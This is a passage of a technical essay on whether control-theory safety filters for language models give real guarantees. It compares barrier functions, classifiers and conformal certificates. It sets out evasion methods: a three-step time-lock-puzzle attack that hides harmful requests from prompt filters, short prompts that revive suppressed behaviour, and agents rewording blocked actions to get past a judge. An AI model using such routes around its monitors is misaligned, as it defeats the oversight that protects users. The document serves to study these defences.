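False alarms are another obstacle. The more precise version of BRT-Align flagged 16% of safe answers, while Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of all queries. The real gap is smaller, because the first figure comes from deliberately provocative prompts and the second from ordinary traffic. Even so, a service with a million queries a day would have to close most of it.

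### The same computation under two names

Several control filters turn out, when written out, to perform a computation that already had another name.

| Control description | Plain description | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Token barrier with γ = 0 | A blocklist | h(new) ≥ 0 · h(now) means h(new) ≥ 0, so the filter removes every token that makes the classifier reject the text |
| Smallest change to the token probabilities | Conditioning on the permitted tokens | The solution is P(t)/S, which is the definition of the probability of t given that the token is a permitted one |
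| Token barrier with lookahead | Rejection sampling of short blocks | The model draws a block, and the program discards it if the classifier's score is too low |
| BarrierSteer with one barrier B | Projection along the classifier's gradient | The steered state is z_prev + u, and inserting the solution for u gives z + s · ∇B/‖∇B‖² |
| BRT-Align's nudge | Best-of-N over random vectors | The program draws many vectors and keeps the one with the highest score |
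| The dialogue filter of Hu, Robey and Liu, in use | A classifier with a threshold | The filter blocks a message when the margin m is at or below η, and never computes h |

The first row contradicts a sentence in the CBF-LLM paper, where Miyaoka and Inoue write that γ = 1 is equivalent to the blocklist. Under their inequality, γ = 1 means h(new) ≥ h(now), so the score can never fall, which a blocklist doesn't require. They define γ as 1 − α, and α = 1 (γ = 0) does give the blocklist, so the sentence may be left over from a version written in terms of α. For γ between 0 and 1, the barrier is a blocklist whose threshold moves with the current score. The barrier rule adds only this moving threshold, which made almost no difference in the experiments for γ between 0 and 0.6.

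BarrierSteer's formula becomes even more familiar if the step starts from the current hidden state z instead of the previous one. With α = 1, the steered state is then

z − B(z) · ∇B/‖∇B‖²,

which is one step of Newton's method towards the boundary. For a flat boundary it is exactly LiSeCo's correction. Tran and colleagues are open about the overlap. They call the same learned function a classifier when it separates safe from unsafe states, a constraint when it controls generation, and a barrier function when it appears in the control condition.

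This reduction depends on the filter being able to move the hidden state in any direction. In the system of Silvestre and colleagues, the filter can move only the first token's hidden state, so the correction depends on both the gradient and how changing one state affects another. Control theory can account for that effect, which a classifier can't do.

### What does not reduce

FUDGE's c estimates how likely the model is to end a text well if left alone, while the safety value function V indicates whether the filter can still prevent failure. Suppose a model ends a certain text badly 95% of the time, but one permitted token always leads to a good ending. Then c is 0.05, but V is positive because the filter can choose that token. A filter based on c intervenes early, while one based on V can wait until the last moment when intervention still works. Grammar filters compute this moment exactly.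 For learned filters, the closest experiment is the driving test by Pandya and colleagues, in which handing control to a competent driver barely helped when the handover was triggered by a monitor that looked one step ahead. No similar comparison seems to exist for harmful text.

**The monitor can be trained with its fallback.** The driving test is also the best evidence for this benefit, but it doesn't separate it from the benefit of looking further ahead, because the failing monitor both looked only one step ahead and had been trained apart from the fallback. A separately trained monitor with a longer horizon might have done just as well as ReGuard's. Joint training should matter most where the fallback's success depends on when it takes over. Anthropic's classifiers can do without joint training because Opus can answer a rerouted question from the beginning.

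A system that only blocks can easily combine classifiers by refusing whenever any of them fires. Combining corrections is harder, because two barriers can each be valid alone while no action satisfies both. For example, one rule may require a car to brake for a wall while another forbids braking because a truck is close behind. Token masks can conflict in the same way if one permits only tokens A and B and another permits only C.

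BarrierSteer's experiment with 14 barriers is the one direct test of whether composing barriers helps, but its best result came from a setting that no longer represented the individual constraints faithfully. Tran and colleagues got better evidence by solving the full quadratic program, which enforces every constraint as written. This left 1.8% of answers harmful, compared with 4.7% for an average single barrier. A shortcut that enforced only the two most violated constraints left 10.6% harmful, worse than the average single barrier. The experiment did not test one barrier trained on all 14 categories together, the obvious alternative for a designer who has all the data.

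Control theory can add a model of what happens after a correction. In perhaps the cleanest experiment, Skifstad and colleagues gave two controllers the same measurements and targets, but only one used a model of how later layers respond. Both nearly eliminated toxic text, but only the one with the layer model kept perplexity close to its original level. Their system steers towards a target instead of staying within a safe set, so the result is evidence for control theory more than for safety filters.

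Proving a control theorem requires stating what the state is, which inputs are available and what is assumed. Someone who had asked what the state was might have noticed that Anthropic's output classifier did not receive the user's prompt. But Anthropic's testers found this gap without a theorem, by attacking the system. No experiment has compared teams that state these premises when designing filters with teams that don't.

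### The dispute over the vocabulary

In their 2026 survey, Nosrati and colleagues give the broadest case for the control view. Control engineers and developers of language models both use feedback to steer a changing system towards a desired outcome, and both need the result to withstand disturbances. Control theory already has tools for analysing such a system's controllability (which states an input can reach), observability (whether the outputs reveal the internal state) and stability (whether small disturbances stay small). The researchers see the most direct use for these tools in structured state-space models, a family of architectures that includes Mamba and already has the form of a control system. They hope for language models "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts".

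The parallels are real but too general to help choose between filters. The survey describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, as a control loop in which the model is the system, human ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. If that counts as control, so does almost any training with feedback. Electromechanical systems are reliable in large part because they have known equations of motion and measurable quantities, and harmful text has neither.

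Miyaoka and Inoue make the more practical argument that an external filter is much faster to change than a model's training. An engineer can switch off a filter while correcting its rule, or add one for readability without touching the one for tone. This is a good reason to prefer filters to retraining, but it applies equally to FUDGE, best-of-N and Anthropic's classifiers.

Tran and colleagues argue that a classifier can detect an unsafe state but doesn't show how to correct it. They distinguish their method from earlier ones that follow a classifier's gradient uphill, because a barrier is a constraint that the correction has to satisfy. In their test, the same learned barrier worked much better with their correction than when it only triggered a fixed one. But they did not test the simplest response to a trigger, a refusal, which would also have stopped every attack that the barrier detected.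 Steering is worthwhile only if the steered answers are more useful than refusals, and the attack success rate doesn't measure that.

Simple baselines can also be strong. On Llama-2-7B, adding safety reminders before and after the user's prompt cut the success rate of the adaptive attack to 2%, about as low as with BarrierSteer. BarrierSteer's advantage there was that the model refused 43% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 68% with the reminders. On Gemma-2-9B, the reminders hardly helped against the attack.

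For most filters on tokens and hidden states, "barrier function" can fairly be described as a new name for a classifier with a threshold, and the name suggests a certainty the classifier doesn't have. Control theory still has something to offer, and guided decoding already borrows from it. As Nosrati and colleagues recount, reinforcement learning grew partly out of optimal control, and the value functions in Controlled Decoding belong to that tradition. The control framing adds most for agents that can't simply stop, because a filter for them has to determine which recoveries are still possible.

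## Do the guarantees of control theory carry over to language models?

The theorem about safety filters holds for any controller, including a language model, but its premises may not hold when the controller is a language model. In the example of the car and the wall, engineers need a model of the car's dynamics whose error has a known limit. If tests show that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², the filter can assume 4 m/s² and allow 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Engineers also need a correct failure set, so the wall must be where the sensor locates it. The brakes must be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands, a condition control engineers call control authority. The car must start inside the safe set, and the fallback must work when the filter switches to it.

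Engineers can check all five premises on a test track, but robots lose much of this advantage once a neural network replaces the exact safety value function V. In the driving test by Pandya and colleagues, even the network given exact coordinates failed in 13.2% of runs, and no theorem gives the share of those failures that were unavoidable from the starting state. A fair comparison is therefore between learned filters for robots and learned filters for text, both of which depend on testing. Failures are still easier to recognize in robots than in text, since anyone can see whether a car has hit a wall.

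### Which premises hold for text

The one-step dynamics are known exactly when a filter acts on tokens, but they have to be assumed when it acts on hidden states. The theorem in Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer assumes that the barriers are smooth, which their choice of network ensures, and that the hidden state moves as the filter pushes it. They defend the second assumption as a local approximation, which the filter renews at every token and never uses to predict a whole text. Robotics uses such approximations too, but a guarantee there also requires a bound on the approximation error, which BarrierSteer's theorem does not include.

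Singh and colleagues sketch what such a limit would do in their idealised transformer. If the network's own motion differs from the model, part of the error affects h directly, and the filter cannot cancel that part immediately. Some clearance can remain if the error is small. But one term in the estimate grows without bound as h approaches the margin, and they do not claim a theorem for this case.

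For conversations and agents, the next state depends on people and websites, and there is no prospect yet of a useful limit on the error in predicting it. The current state is also uncertain, because ReGuard's input is a written description that can fit several situations. A cautious filter would accept only actions that are safe in all of them. Pandya and colleagues mention such a filter but use a single best estimate of the state.

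The failure set is a bigger problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not send any recipient more than a fixed sum per day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal data to people outside an approved list. Software can check the first two rules exactly, but the third needs a judge to decide what counts as personal data, and the judge can be wrong.

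Even an accurate classifier can let through a high proportion of harmful answers. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful answers and never rejects a harmless one, and the program draws new answers until one passes. If 20% of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, 1.2% of the answers that pass will be harmful. If a jailbreak raises the share of harmful answers from 20% to 99%, 83% of the answers that pass will be harmful, even though the classifier still catches 95% of the harmful ones. People can estimate a classifier's error rate by grading a sample of texts, but the theorems hold only if the classifier is right on every text the filter might let through, and no sample can establish that.

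A filter on tokens has complete control authority because it can force the model to write any text. The difficulty is determining which text to force. Filters on hidden states can also apply a push of any size, but nobody has shown how far a push at one layer can change the words a real model eventually writes. The algorithm of Singh and colleagues includes a branch for states where the push has no influence. In those states, the filter passes the original input through if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise, the certificate no longer holds.

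A car's owner can choose where the car starts, but a chatbot starts from a prompt, which an attacker may have written. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the prompt determines both h and its rate of change, so a program could test the starting condition before generating anything. The obvious response to a failed test is to refuse the prompt, which doesn't require control theory.

Refusal gives chatbots a fallback that most robots lack. Ray proves a version of this for tool calls. If a policy only forbids certain things from ever happening, blocking a call cannot violate it, so software that can block calls can always comply. This doesn't hold for policies that require something to happen, such as a confirmation that must eventually follow every payment. Once the payment has gone through, the software can't make the agent confirm it, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that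 were going to confirm. The proof assumes that a blocked call has no effect on the world, so it doesn't cover cases in which delay causes harm.

The next table lists the main theorems.

| Method | What the theorem is about | Main premise | Checked on the model used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token masks from an automaton | The text obeys a formal rule | The filter controls every token, and the rule includes the length limit | No check of the model needed |
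| CBF-LLM | A classifier's score stays at or above 0 | A permitted token always exists | Not proved, though the experiments evidently found enough |
| BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues | A hidden state stays in or returns to a learned region | The state moves as the filter pushes it, and the region matches real safety | The region partly, on new requests. The motion does not match how a transformer computes the next token |
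| Activation-LQR | Distance of hidden states from a reference path | A limit on how curved each layer's response is | Estimated from samples. Ten runs on Gemma-2-2B stayed within the bound |
| Silvestre and colleagues | A toxicity score during one pass through an idealised transformer | The first hidden state can steer the last one everywhere in the safe set | No, and it cannot hold on the whole safe set |
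| Singh and colleagues | The same score, with a margin | The same influence, within an operating region | Only on a two-token toy, with a test that can miss failures |
| Value-filtered decoding | Every finished answer is safe | Exact probabilities of a safe ending | No, a trained network estimates them |
| InferenceGuard, Ji and colleagues | Total cost stays within a budget with probability 1 | The program uses an optimal policy | No, a search stands in for it, and 91% of Alpaca-7B's answers met the budget |
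| Dialogue filter of Hu, Robey and Liu | No reply in a conversation is harmful | Correct forecasts for every message a user might send | No, since nobody can list the messages |
| ProbGuard | Error in an estimated probability of staying safe | Enough recorded runs, and facts that include everything relevant | No, the tests used 30 runs where the theorem needs at least 185 |
| ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues | The system never fails from a safe start | The monitor knows when its fallback will work | Yes, in a simulator, and it missed 44% of the unrecoverable actions |

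ReGuard looks bad in the last column mainly because its premise could be tested. The simulator could run each proposed action followed by the fallback and record whether the car survived. No equivalent simulator exists for most of the other learned filters.

### What an outside filter cannot catch

Even a well-tested filter has computational limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In their proof, they hide the harmful request behind a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve.

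In the standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder of r^(2^t) after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can do this by starting with r, then squaring and taking the remainder t times in a row. Cryptographers assume that there is no faster way without the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. For example, with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2^4 = 16 directly. This shortcut saves a huge amount of work when the primes and t are large.

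The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. To anyone who cannot solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. A harmless prompt generator, which is itself a small language model, normally picks its words with random draws. The attacker uses the bits in place of those draws, and the result reads like any other harmless prompt.
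3. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that runs much faster than the target model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it has to either block harmless prompts along with the attack or let the attack through.

Besides the puzzles, the theorem assumes that the filter has far less computing time than the model, that it must accept harmless prompts, and that there are a great many of these. It also needs a target model built to carry out the third step. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical allowed the theft of more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but the theorem establishes only that no method can produce a fast prompt filter for every possible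 language model, so a filter may still work for a particular one.

If the model cooperates with the attacker, a filter fails even when given more computing time, as long as the amount is realistic. This holds when the two share a secret key, or when the model has a public key whose private half the filter lacks, and the proofs need weaker or more familiar cryptographic assumptions. Rewriting the prompt might scramble the hidden bits. A further theorem shows that this defence fails too, but it requires a text watermark that survives the filter's edits, and fully provable watermarks of this kind don't exist yet.

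In the basic attack, the model's answer is harmful in plain words, so an output filter could still catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies when harm is hard to recognise, since, as they point out, filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. In the proof, an answer is harmful because its choice of words hides a message that neither the model nor the filter could decode in any realistic time.

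These results cover classifiers outside the model that accept or reject prompts or finished answers, including the dialogue filter of Hu, Robey and Liu. They don't cover the exact rules for tokens and tool calls, where recognising a violation is easy, or BarrierSteer and Anthropic's probes, which read hidden states. A model that decrypts a harmful request has to represent it somewhere in its computation, where a probe might find it, but no theorem guarantees that one will. Whether the results cover CBF-LLM is less clear, because it works from outside the model but changes the choice of words during generation, which would probably destroy a message hidden in that choice.

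### Bringing suppressed behaviour back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit of a different kind, on training that makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. They write the model's distribution P over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good.

After safety training the weight w may be tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the way that best fits what it has read. If each sentence of a prompt is more typical of P_bad than of P_good, the weight of P_bad grows with every sentence. Let g be the smallest average gap per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Some prompt of about

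(1/g) · ( ln(1/w) + ln(1/e) + ln 4 )

sentences then makes the model's average behaviour as bad as that of P_bad, to within e on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose w is about 1 in 66 million, so that ln(1/w) = 18, and g = 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of P_bad by exp(5), or about 148. The odds are 20 to 1 against P_bad after three sentences and 7 to 1 in favour after four. For Llama models and traits such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues consider values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/w) and 5 to 20 for g plausible. With e = 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences for these ranges.

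Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the badly behaved part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour deteriorated when the prompt reached about three sentences, as predicted, and a standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. The gap g was roughly five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the untrained one. They therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

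The mixture is a mild assumption, since any distribution can be written as a mixture of two. The stronger assumptions are that the gap never falls below g, however long the prompt, and that P_bad still produces bad output after any prompt. The experiment used a stand-in for P_bad and a few sentences, so it supports these assumptions only under those conditions.

The theorem covers safety training and system prompts. An extension covers best-of-n sampling, where the attacker needs only ln(n)/g more sentences, or less than one when n = 100 and g = 5. This result does not cover filters that may refuse all n answers, or masks that reduce the probability of a behaviour to zero. Wolf and colleagues do not analyse steering of hidden states, but they recommend such methods in response to their findings. The theorem might apply to a filter based on a fallible classifier, because some harmful texts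 keep a probability above zero, but nobody knows whether the filtered model still has a large enough gap g.

The attack prompts of Wolf and colleagues work on ordinary models, but they consist of badly behaved text, which a prompt filter could recognise. Those of Ball and colleagues look harmless but work only on specially built models. Neither theorem shows that every ordinary model has a harmless-looking attack prompt.

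### What testing can establish

When a theorem's premises cannot be established, testing can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a filter completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is below 5% when p exceeds 1%, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound holds for any filter and any model, whatever the dynamics, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

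Small rates add up over long tasks. If a filtered agent commits a violation at 0.1% of its steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

To keep the chance of a violation in a 1,000-step run below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and it would take about 300,000 steps without a failure to show that. Independence between steps matters because an average rate of 0.1% per step could mean one violation in every 1,000-step run, or one run in a thousand that goes wrong at every step. Testing whole runs avoids this problem, because 300 runs without a violation limit the failure rate per run to 1% however violations are distributed within a run.

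Several papers from 2026 turn this kind of reasoning into certificates for language models. Most use *conformal* methods, which set a filter's threshold on a calibration set of examples with known outcomes. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a filter that checks text claim by claim and rewrites any claim that a guard model rejects. They run the filtered model on N calibration prompts and average the guard model's estimates of how likely each answer is to be unsafe. If this average is a, the true average is at most the number b above a that satisfies

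a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) = ln(1/q)/N,

where q is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. (They also compute a second bound and use the lower of the two.) With a = 0, N = 300 and q = 5%, b is 1%, as in the calculation above. With a = 2% and N = 1,000, it is a little over 3%. An engineer who wants to try ten settings and keep any that pass can divide q among them, allowing each a 0.5% chance of error.

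Risk here means the guard model's own score, so a harmful answer that the guard model rates as safe lowers the certified risk. The certificate also limits only the average risk over prompts, so individual answers can be much worse.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that rewriting rejected claims gives the same distribution as discarding every text that contains one. This doesn't seem to hold in general. The program goes back only to the start of the rejected claim, so an opening that nearly always leads to a rejected claim keeps its full probability, like the token in the grammar example that kept 90% when it should have had 9%. This problem doesn't affect the risk bound, because the risk is measured on the text the program actually produces.

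For agents that operate phones, *CORA* (2026) uses n recorded actions to choose the most permissive alarm threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 recorded actions and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. This keeps the expected rate of executed harmful actions within the target on new data. With fewer than 99 recorded actions, no threshold meets that target. *CORA* presents this as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the filter lets only a fifth of the proposals through, up to 5% of the executed actions can be harmful. Even at 1% per executed action, 18% of 20-action tasks would contain a harmful action if the errors are independent.

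A filter that can only withhold answers must withhold a minimum share of them to meet an error target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies this for tasks such as data extraction and question answering. If a share m of the answers is wrong and the target for delivered answers is r, the filter must withhold at least (m − r)/(1 − r) of all answers. With 20% wrong and a target of 5%, even a filter that withholds only wrong answers must withhold 15.8% of all answers. By the same formula, a filter that can only withhold Alpaca-7B's answers would have to refuse about 70% of the prompts in InferenceGuard's test to bring over-budget answers down to 1% of those delivered.

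A certificate does not improve the judge it relies on. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that the information available to a judge determines the best possible trade-off between false alarms and misses. No combination of judges that see the same information can do better. If the judge is poor enough, the only threshold that meets the target may block everything.

### When the inputs change

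These calibration methods assume *exchangeability*, meaning the calibration cases and the new cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. The filter itself can break this assumption. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations, and a blocked agent rewords its action and tries again. If the misses are independent, 64% of violations get through within 20 attempts. A calibration set collected without the filter contains none of these retries. Ray proves that such data may not determine how the filtered agent will behave, and recommends rerunning the agent with the filter in place.

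A change in the users or the environment has a similar effect. If the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most d, the failure rate can rise by at most d, so a certified rate of 1% could become as high as 6% when d is 0.05. But an attacker can choose prompts that never appeared in the calibration set, which makes d equal to 1 and the bound useless.

BarrierSteer was tested on Gemma-2-9B with 80 requests and nine standard attack methods. If these gave 720 independent trials without a success, the success rate of such attacks would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. That bound does not cover the adaptive attack, which succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs.

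Some methods drop exchangeability and adjust the filter as they go. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give an agent a caution level λ. The higher λ is, the more the agent prefers actions that a group of overseers rates like a conservative baseline, such as doing nothing. After every step,

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − r),

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, r is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With r = 2%, one violation raises λ by as much as 49 clean steps lower it. Adding up the steps shows that the number of violations in T steps is

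r · T + (final λ − starting λ)/η.

When λ is high enough, the agent always chooses the baseline. So if the baseline is harmless, λ stays bounded, and the average violation rate falls to r or below as T increases. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the violation rates came close to their targets.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object that a limit on the long-run average error rate still allows periods of frequent errors. Their method limits the error rate among the answers a system releases, and the limit applies at every moment rather than only in the long run. The error rate may exceed its target by a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. They designed the method for models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and the proof assumes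 that a calibrated confidence score ranks answers correctly by risk.

Both methods need reliable feedback on what went wrong, and harmful advice or a leaked secret may produce none for months. Overman and Bayati's method also permits more risk after every step without a violation, so the actions it allows can become riskier until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for coding errors that a later test catches, but not for an agent whose first violation could empty a bank account.
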